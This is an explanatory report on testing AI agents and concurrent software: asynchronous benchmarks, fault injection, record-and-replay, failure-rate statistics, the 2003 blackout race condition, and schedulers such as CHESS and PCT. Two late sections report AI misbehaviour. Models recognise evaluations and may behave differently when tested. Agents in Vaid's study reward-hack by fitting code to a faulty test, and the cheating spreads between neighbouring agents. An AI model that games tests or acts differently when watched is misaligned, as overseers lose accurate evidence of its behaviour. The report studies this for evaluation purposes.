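*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests a main agent that hands parts of a job to helper agents and keeps working while they run. In one of its 200 tasks, a helper reports that a program's tests pass. A second helper then tidies up the code, so the first helper's report no longer applies to the code that the main agent is about to release. The main agent gets no warning and has to work out for itself that it must run the tests again.

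Such cases would be hard to compare if results arrived as soon as the helpers finished, because the order could change from run to run. Zeng and colleagues hold each result in a queue and release it when the task reaches a defined state, for example once the main agent has received another helper's report. Each task then has one planned order of arrival, and the software does not search through other orders.

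For each planned arrival, a hidden contract lists what the agent must change, what it must leave alone, what it must not do and what it must check again, along with the required final result. The score gives equal weight to process and outcome:

score = 100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2,

where *P* is the average over the process requirements that apply and *Q* is the share of the outcome achieved. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra had to add late requirements to a research proposal. It added them and kept the original goals, but it never properly checked the revision. No prohibited change applied, so *P* was 2/3. The final document was right, so *Q* was 1 and the score came to 83.3. An oracle that read only the document would have given full marks. If an agent does something prohibited and later repairs it, the repair can raise *Q* but does not restore the lost part of *P*.

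Nine agents, running models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged between 19.2 and 45.1. Their weakest category was duplicate messages, with a mean of 8.6. In those tasks the right response to a repeated report is to take no further action, as when a customer presses "submit" twice and the refund agent must not act again. Some of the low scores occur because an agent that ends its run before the planned message arrives scores zero for it. All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one than when they came in a single batch at the end. The average difference was small, with success rates of 26.0% for separate arrivals and 29.7% for the batch.

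### Injecting faults between the agent and its tools

Real tools fail in ways that a simulated database does not. A payment service may time out, refuse a request because too many have arrived, or return an incomplete reply. Developers seldom test for such failures. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concerned security. They add that agent frameworks rarely give developers a way to cause faults on purpose.

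Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, built one by wrapping every tool in a small program. For each tool call, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose either no fault or one from a list with set probabilities.
2. If it chose no fault, it runs the tool and returns the true reply.
3. If it chose a fault that a second attempt could overcome, such as a timeout, it returns an error message and does not run the tool.
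4. If it chose any other fault, such as a change in the format of the data, it runs the tool and returns an altered reply.

Because of the third step, a timeout under this algorithm always means that nothing happened, so the agent can safely try again. A real payment service can time out after making the payment, and an agent that tries again then pays twice. ReliabilityBench rewards retrying but never penalizes duplicate actions like this, which are the most dangerous consequence of retrying.

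Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks across scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. An oracle checked the final state of each task. Gupta ran every task twice under every combination of two agent designs, faults present or absent, and three degrees of rewording in the instructions, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

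The clearest result is that agents passed less often when the instructions were harder to follow. With plain instructions, agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%). When Gupta paraphrased the instructions and added distractions and mid-task corrections, they passed 141 of 160 (88.1%). There is much less evidence for comparing fault types, since each type had only 80 runs, at a setting that aimed to disturb about one call in six.

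| Faults injected | Runs passed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Partial replies only | 78 |
| A mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But they led to only two more failures than the mixture did, and the 80 runs are repeats of the same 20 tasks, so chance could easily have produced the whole ranking. Gupta also advises developers to expect an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark to achieve 70–80% in production, but two models and 20 synthetic tasks cannot support such a general rule. The algorithm is more useful than the numbers, because any developer can wrap their own tools in the same way.

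A much larger experiment suggests that partial content deserves more attention than its near-perfect score in the table implies. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages that agents send to one another in more than 29,000 runs. They confirmed that each fault had reached its target, because a run that ends before the planned fault occurs can look like a success. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The figure was 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. A shortened message still reads like a normal one, so the agent has no error to react to, as it would after a timeout.

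Zhou and colleagues also compared two remedies. Changing the language model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed cases, while switching to an arrangement that gave the final agent another route to the same evidence rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. For this kind of fault, the surrounding system's design mattered more than the choice of model.

### Five assumptions that agents strain

Classical software testing was developed for programs that behave more predictably than agents do. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, identifies five assumptions of classical testing that hold less well for agents.

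| Aspect | Classical assumption | What happens with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | Runs from one starting state take different paths |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, plus some integration tests, support claims about the whole | Failures often arise from the way the model, tools, memory and users interact |
| Specification | Requirements fit explicit rules for inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context |
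| Environment | Stable stand-ins can replace the outside world | Behaviour depends on changing data, services and people |
| Time | Developers can establish correctness before release | Behaviour drifts as memory, models and workflows change |

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that this picture of classical testing is simplified. Conventional software can also strain these assumptions, as the AWS outage showed. But agents strain all five at once, so a test suite that relies on these assumptions can look thorough while providing little assurance.

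Only 14 of the 262 papers centre on validity over time, the fewest for any of the survey's five themes, while 105 centre on behaviour in general. A single reviewer chose which papers to include, and the totals measure the amount of research, not its quality. Mirto and colleagues are also mainly concerned with slow changes, such as drift after a model update, so the 14 papers are not a count of work on race conditions. The survey stops at March 2026, too early to include Async-RBench. Even so, the proportion is so low that a more careful selection would probably still include few papers on validity over time.

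### Why the same test gives different runs

Of the five assumptions, developers first notice the failure of determinacy, when a test fails and then passes after they rerun it without having changed anything. Huo and colleagues compare this with the "flaky" tests of ordinary software and note that a developer often cannot tell whether such a failure came from a real defect, an unlucky sample or a change in the environment.

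Sampling is the most obvious cause. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the software picks one at random, favoring tokens with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that repeated calls can differ even at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable. One reason is that computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions affects the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up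 the numbers behind each token's score. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference that results can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output follows from that choice. The developer cannot control this, because the batch depends on what other customers are sending.

A long run is likely to depart from the original even if each response rarely does. If each response had an independent 1% chance of departing in a way that mattered, a run of 100 responses would follow the original path only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

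Runs can also differ because the outside world has changed. A tool that reads live data may return something different on the second run because a customer has changed an order or a colleague has restarted a server. Resetting a simulated database removes this cause, but it doesn't help with a failure that happened in production, where the original state is gone. A simulated customer also adds variation, because it is a language model too.

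Developers can repeat a test many times and report how often it passes, but they have to decide how many repeats are enough. To learn whether a repair would have prevented a particular failure, they can record the run and replay it.

### Recording a run and replaying part of it

Chronicle is a tool that records agent runs. The developer marks the points in the program where a second run could turn out differently, which Chawla and Koul call boundaries. These are the calls to the model, the calls to tools and the decisions about which step comes next. Each time the agent reaches a boundary, Chronicle saves the input and output as a numbered entry, so the third call to the model is recorded separately from the first two.

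In a full replay, each call to the model or a tool returns its saved output, without contacting the model or running the tool. This tests the program's ordinary code between those calls. It cannot test a repair to a tool, because the replay returns the old result without running the new code.

A cut-point replay solves that problem by running some boundaries live. In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a user asked a trading agent to sell about $1,000 worth of a stock. The agent passed the figure on as a number of shares, so the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit on order value. To test it, Chronicle takes the model's first response from the record, including the mistaken request, and sends it to the new version of the tool. The test passes if the tool refuses the order. The developer can rerun the test after every code change without relying on the model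 to make the same mistake again.

Chawla and Koul built six such cases:

- a refund agent that used the order number as the amount
- an invoice in the wrong currency
- the share sale
- an email to far too many people
- a payout to a substituted account
- the deletion of a production file

In all six cases, the cut-point test failed on the original code, passed once the tool had a suitable guard, and still passed after harmless edits. A test that replaced every boundary with its saved output failed in all three situations, so its results did not distinguish the repaired code from the broken code. Full replay of the six cases gave identical results in all 20 repetitions, with no model calls.

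Chawla and Koul also introduced 192 small errors into the guards to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case, for example because they altered code that this input never reached. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests are designed to ignore, such as a status label. No undetected error let the recorded harmful action through. But each test covers only one input, so a guard that stops a $190,000 sale in the recording might still allow a different bad order.

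Chawla and Koul replaced the language model in the six agents with a program that always gives the same output, so the 20 identical repetitions confirm that the replay machinery works but do not show how well it works with a live model. They also wrote the failures, the guards and the tests together, and each case has only three steps, with no loops or retries.

Chronicle's recordings can also be incomplete. If a developer forgets to mark a call whose result can vary, that call runs live during the replay without warning. A marked step that also reads a clock or a database may behave differently when run live, because Chronicle saved its input and output but not the state it read. A live step that deletes files will delete real files unless the developer points it at a sandbox.

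Chronicle's largest gap is that it doesn't check the order of different boundaries, only that each occurs as many times as in the recording. In Khan's deployment example, where the agent opened live traffic to a database that did not yet exist, each of the five tools ran exactly once in both the right order and the wrong one, so the counts would match. Chronicle also cannot record concurrent tool calls, which is how that fault arose. Chawla and Koul say that a lightweight check on the sequence would close the first gap. It would alert a developer when new code changed the recorded order, but it would not reveal orders that had never occurred. A recording of one refund agent working undisturbed contains a single interleaving, so replaying it would never produce the second payment.

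## How many test runs a reliability claim needs

Replaying a recording can show whether a repair stops one known failure. To find out how often an agent fails, developers have to run the live agent many times and count the failures. Stronger reliability claims require more runs, and the strongest require more than is feasible.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* on each run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

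1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and the chance that all *k* succeed is

*p*ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a coding agent whose user can try several patches and keep one that works. The shop needs every run of its refund agent to succeed, because each one pays a real customer. For a 90% chance of eight correct refunds in a row, the agent must succeed 98.7% of the time.

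Benchmark averages do not follow the second formula, because tasks differ in difficulty. In the simulated bank described earlier, a model that completes 25.5% of tasks on one attempt would complete 0.4% on all four attempts if every task were equally hard. The best observed result on all four attempts was 13.4%, which suggests that agents pass some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A developer should estimate *p* for each task separately before raising it to a power.

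### The rule of three

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability *f* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

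*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same steps with 1% in place of 5% give a bound of 4.6/*n* at 99% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both bounds for industrial safety software.

After 300 clean runs, the shop can claim a failure rate below 1%. At a thousand refunds a day, that still allows up to ten wrong refunds daily. After 30,000 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 10,000, or at most one wrong refund every ten days.

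A rare ordering fault can easily occur at a rate below either bound. For a conventional program with a 5-millisecond gap between check and use, and a record that changes once an hour, the chance of a change in the gap was about 1 in 720,000. The table shows how likely a test is to encounter a fault that occurs at that rate.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a test of this length meets the fault |
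|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 2.16 million | 1 in 720,000 | 19 in 20 |

Doing 2.16 million runs one after another, at 30 seconds each, would take just over two years. The runs would count as evidence only if the test bench let something else change the record.

### Claims too strong to test

Thirty thousand runs may be enough for an agent with a $50 refund limit, but software that controls an aircraft must be far more reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target of at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so engineers who test *n* copies in parallel can expect to wait 10¹⁰/*n* hours for the first failure.

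| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these waits are too short, because a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli add that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies of such systems because they are so expensive.

Engineers could instead debug the program, measure how its failure rate falls with each repair, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

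The wait grows because frequent faults appear first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) illustrates this with data on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one of these faults hardly improves the system's reliability, and the next is just as hard to find.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Some agents receive only a few requests a day, but their runs are slow. At 30 seconds a run, the expected wait in this example would be about 400 years.

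Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean history implies about the future. As Littlewood summarises it, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. The result follows if every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, since the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

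By this formula, an agent must run for 99 years without failure to have a 99% chance of running another year without failure. An observer who knows only that the refund agent has worked for a year should give it a 50% chance of working for the next.

### Modest targets and other evidence

These arguments limit how reliable engineers can show a system to be before it enters service. Littlewood stresses that engineers may still build a system that is more reliable than they can show, and some civil aircraft have had excellent safety records. Tests can still support more modest claims. About 4,600 trials without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 give the same confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test on the larger scale for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

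That test came after the station had its licence. For the licensing decision, experts had combined evidence about how the software was written, an automated analysis of its code and a large set of tests that did not represent real operating conditions. The consensus was that this evidence supported a figure of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of 1 in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that the weaker figure was enough.

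Engineers can give prior evidence a numerical weight. Suppose the shop's engineers judge that a review of the payment code counts for as much as 1,000 clean runs. If they observe 2,000 clean runs, a Bayesian calculation gives a bound on the failure rate of about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Without the review, they would have needed 3,000 clean runs. But for a claim of one failure in a billion, the review would have to count for almost three billion runs, and the tests would contribute almost nothing. Littlewood also warns that experts find it hard to judge how far different kinds of evidence overlap.

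Adding a simple backup can support a stronger reliability claim than testing alone. If a complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that its backup is perfect, Littlewood's calculation gives a combined failure rate of one in a million, provided that the system failing and the backup being flawed are independent. For the shop, the backup could be a database rule that refuses a second refund.

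A repair can introduce a new fault, so for critical software Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the clean runs since the last change. Developers who adjust an agent's prompt after every failed test may therefore have far fewer relevant runs than they have logged.

Testing can check whether an agent doing ordinary business work meets a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and possibly 1 in 10,000 if runs are cheap. Both figures assume that the runs meet the conditions the mathematics requires.

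### Whether the tests resemble real use

Ladkin and Littlewood list those conditions. The chance of failure must stay constant, earlier runs must not affect later ones, the inputs must occur as often in the test as in use, and the testers must detect every failure. The condition about inputs is strict because one unfamiliar input can make a program fail every time. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

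Undetected failures weaken the bound. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, *n* apparently clean runs support a bound of 6/*n*, twice the usual 3/*n*. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a second payment recorded outside the test database, the runs give no bound for that kind.

Agents pose a difficulty that older software did not, because a language model may recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by how often the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model in each family did best.

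This measures what models can do when asked. The evidence is mixed on whether they notice tests unprompted and then behave differently. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed their awareness of the test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

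The error could also go the other way, because a model may behave worse in a simulation if it concludes that its actions have no consequences, as Li and colleagues point out. Either way, clean runs in a test that the model can recognise support a claim about its behaviour in such tests, and more runs will not remove the bias.

Realistic tests should make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute took tasks from their own staff's use of a coding agent and ran them inside the test software. Because the tasks were real, the researchers could tell whether the software itself was revealing the test. But some tasks will look suspicious in any setting, because they involve dangerous work that nobody yet gives a model in real life.

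Whether a model can recognize a test matters most for misconduct that it could choose to avoid. It matters less for the double refund, where the bigger risk is that the test runs only one copy of the agent.

### Agents that influence one another

The assumption of independence fails when agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test. Among agents that ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and worked alone, 7% cheated.

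Vaid then connected agents running the same model in networks of 256. In each round, every agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds.

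Neighbours can resemble each other for reasons other than influence, so the gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that cheating spread. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence that it did. When Vaid added a single cheat, marked as accepted, to the record of teammates' work, cheating by GPT-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. After an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated.

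The effect is far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to refunds or server maintenance.

Influence of this kind undermines a reliability claim in two ways. First, tests of agents working alone can measure the wrong rate. A million more solo runs would have made the 7% figure very precise but would not have shown what happens in a team. Second, tests of whole teams provide less information than tests of the same number of independent agents. Suppose a developer runs 12 teams of 256 agents and sees no failures. If all 3,072 results were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. If the members of each team always failed or succeeded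 together, there would be only 12 independent results, and the bound would be 22%. Real teams fall between these extremes, so developers should report the number of teams as well as the number of agents.

### Forecasting from the worst samples

Counting failures wastes information, because some clean runs come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They began with the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which can be tiny but is seldom zero. Their method then has four steps:

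1. Estimate that probability, *p*, for every prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the much smaller share that corresponds to the number of prompts expected in use.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then cause harm about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

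Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false confidence. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test set, and the prompts for testing and simulated use came from the same source.

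Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on real conversations, using prompts marked as toxic from a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that the method assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. If one dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the milder prompts.

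Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models to make the forecast line fit better, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a grid game with traps. But they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

Estimating *p* for a single prompt also takes many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that reliably measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer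 by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that had become 1,000 times more likely therefore counted as a thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues showed that testing a single response to each request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave only its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also had a large effect. For one request, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to almost one in five.

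*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original model produces. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies, not on long runs with tool calls.

A race condition would need a different score from the probability of a piece of text, such as the number of milliseconds by which two conflicting steps missed each other. Engineers could then extrapolate from the narrowest misses, but only if their tests let the activities containing those steps overlap.

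## Searching for the rare orderings that cause failures

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. One of its direct causes was an alarm software failure at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, which engineers later traced to a race condition. The software had run for millions of hours without anyone noticing the fault.

### The alarm fault behind the blackout

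FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The alarm process had stalled while handling one event, and new data piled up behind it. Its server failed at 14:41. The system moved the process, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The operators didn't know that the alarms had stopped, and they discounted phone calls about worsening conditions. A dispatcher didn't realise that the alarms weren't working until 15:42.

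In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), Mike Unum of GE Energy, which made the software, explained that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. That afternoon they did, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. Unum said the software had previously run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. That is over 340 years, so it must be a total across many installations. FirstEnergy's spokesman also said the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day" (OODA Loop, 2004).

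Such a record is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of three, three million hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than one failure per million hours, even if those hours met all the rule's assumptions. GE had more than 100 utilities as customers. A hundred systems running continuously total 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year across those systems.

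GE's engineers worked through about a million lines of alarm code with the utility and outside consultants. They reproduced the crash in a laboratory by inserting delays into the code while feeding it alarms. They identified the race about eight weeks after the blackout, and GE sent a patch to all its customers. Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault. That is probably true of more testing of the same kind, but inserting delays is also a form of testing, and engineers could have done it earlier if they had known where to put the delays.

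The software was one of several causes, and the task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that blamed its product and pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information about the grid.

### Twenty orderings of two refunds

A fault can be rare in operation and still be easy to produce for anyone who controls the order of events. In the refund example, two copies of the agent each make three calls: read the order, pay, and mark the order as refunded. Each copy's own calls stay in sequence, so the number of ways to interleave them is

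6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

The customer receives a single refund only if one copy reads the order after the other has marked it. Reading is a copy's first call and marking is its last, so one copy must finish before the other starts. That happens in 2 of the 20 orderings, and in the other 18 the customer receives two refunds.

Suppose that two requests for the same order arrive at independent random times in a day, and that each copy takes 60 seconds from reading the order to marking it. The copies pay twice only if they start within 60 seconds of each other, a chance of about 1 in 720. A tool that picked one of the 20 orderings at random would cause the double payment nine times in ten.

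Ordinary load testing leaves the ordering of operations to chance. Developers run the same operations many times, often under heavy traffic, and hope the timing varies enough to produce different orderings. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fray*, describe rerunning tests this way as the usual practice for Java programs. But the same code on the same machine tends to take about the same time, so most runs repeat earlier orderings.

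In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues compared load testing with their own method, which controls the order in which threads run. Threads are sequences of instructions that a program runs concurrently. The researchers marked 20 events in the code of a small program whose threads share a queue of work. These events could form 168 different pairs. Load testing covered at most 20% of the pairs in 8,192 runs, and further runs added no new ones. Their own method eventually covered them all.

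### Limiting the number of forced switches

A controlled scheduler, rather than the operating system, chooses the order in which threads run. It pauses the threads at chosen points, lets one continue at a time and records each choice, so developers can repeat a failing order exactly. It cannot try every order in a large program. Two agents that make ten calls each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three agents can do so in about 5.6 trillion.

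CHESS, a Microsoft tool that Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues describe in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, therefore starts with the simplest orders. Some switches between threads are unavoidable, because a thread has finished or has to wait. In a forced switch, the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. CHESS searches roughly as follows:

1. It runs the test without forced switches and records the points where another thread could have run.
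2. It restarts the test, repeats the recorded choices up to one of those points and forces a switch there.
3. It lets the threads run to the end and checks for a crash, a failed assertion or a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever.
4. After trying every single switch, it tries combinations of two, and so on up to a limit.

For a test with *k* steps, the number of orderings with *c* forced switches grows roughly as *k*ᶜ, while the total number of orderings grows exponentially with *k*. In the refund example, the two orderings without a forced switch are safe, and the four with one forced switch all result in a double refund. CHESS would therefore find the fault by its third run.

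A nightly test of a Microsoft library failed after passing for many months. CHESS reproduced the failure in just over 20 seconds, after trying 6,737 interleavings. One worker had registered to process a set of tasks while another was cancelling them, and the code had not recorded that a cancellation was in progress.

CHESS found 27 bugs in eight Microsoft systems, 25 of them previously unknown. Of those, 21 had never shown up in many months of load testing. The other four had caused occasional failures that nobody could explain, and CHESS reproduced them with fewer than ten threads and two forced switches. Microsoft's own testers found more than half of the 27 bugs, which suggests that the tool worked for people other than its inventors.

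CHESS saves time by not forcing thread switches inside libraries that developers assume to be safe, so it can miss faults in how those libraries interact with the rest of the program. It also relies on developers to supply the test's inputs and reset its environment. If something outside the scheduler's control changes and makes a thread behave differently on a repeat run, CHESS retries and eventually abandons that branch of the search.

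### Random priorities with a guaranteed chance

Burckhardt and colleagues' method, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), chooses orderings at random with a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a fault. That minimum depends on the fault's depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. The double refund has a depth of 2 because each of the two copies must read before the other marks.

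For a test with *n* threads, at most *k* steps and a fault of depth *d*, PCT does the following:

1. It gives the threads different random priorities.
2. It picks *d* − 1 steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that is able to continue.
4. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the starting priorities, so another thread can overtake it.

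Each run then finds the fault with a probability of at least

1 / (*n* *k*ᵈ⁻¹).

The factor 1/*n* comes from giving the right thread the lowest priority, and each factor 1/*k* comes from placing a change point at the right step. With two copies of the refund agent and six calls, the guarantee is 1/(2 × 6), or 1/12. The actual chance is 1/3 because, whichever copy goes first, the fault appears if the change comes after that copy's first or second call, which are two of the six possible places. Eight runs therefore have a 96% chance of exposing the fault. Based on the guarantee alone, a developer would need 35 runs to reach 95%.

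Tossing a coin before each step would work even better here, with a 3 in 4 chance of producing a double payment. But coin tossing rarely finds faults that require one thread to get far ahead of another. If a fault appears only when one thread completes 22 steps before a second thread takes its first, the coin must land the same way 22 times in a row, which happens about once in 4.2 million runs. PCT produces that order half the time, because it only has to give the first thread the higher priority.

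Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known faults a million times under each method. They tuned both alternatives to do as well as possible. The table gives the share of runs that exposed the fault in four of these programs.

| Program | Heavy load | Random delays | PCT | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT, a numerical program | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| PBZIP2, a file compressor | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
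| Work-sharing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad, a system for distributed computing | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

PCT often did far better than its guarantee because there are usually several ways to trigger the same fault. The comparison with CHESS is less convincing. PCT found the queue fault on its 6th run and CHESS took about 200 runs, but PCT's success rate of 0.2% implies an average of 500. PCT's early success was probably luck, unless the two measurements used different settings.

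PCT gives a probability of detecting a fault of up to a chosen depth, and only for the inputs in the test, so it can't show that a fault is absent. The test also needs an oracle that can detect the failure.

### Equivalent orderings and data races

Partial-order reduction shortens a search by testing only one ordering from each group that must give the same result. Two steps are independent if swapping them changes nothing, as when two agents read the same record or update unrelated ones. If swapping independent steps turns one ordering into another, testing either is enough.

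If two copies of the refund agent handle different orders, no call by one affects the other, so all 20 orderings of their calls are equivalent and one run covers them. If they handle the same order, one copy's read and the other's mark are not independent, because the read returns a different answer after the mark. Suppose it makes no difference which payment goes through first or which copy writes the mark last. The 20 orderings then fall into three groups: the first copy finishes before the second starts, the second finishes before the first starts, or the two overlap. One run from each group covers all 20 orderings, and the 18 faulty ones are all in the third group.

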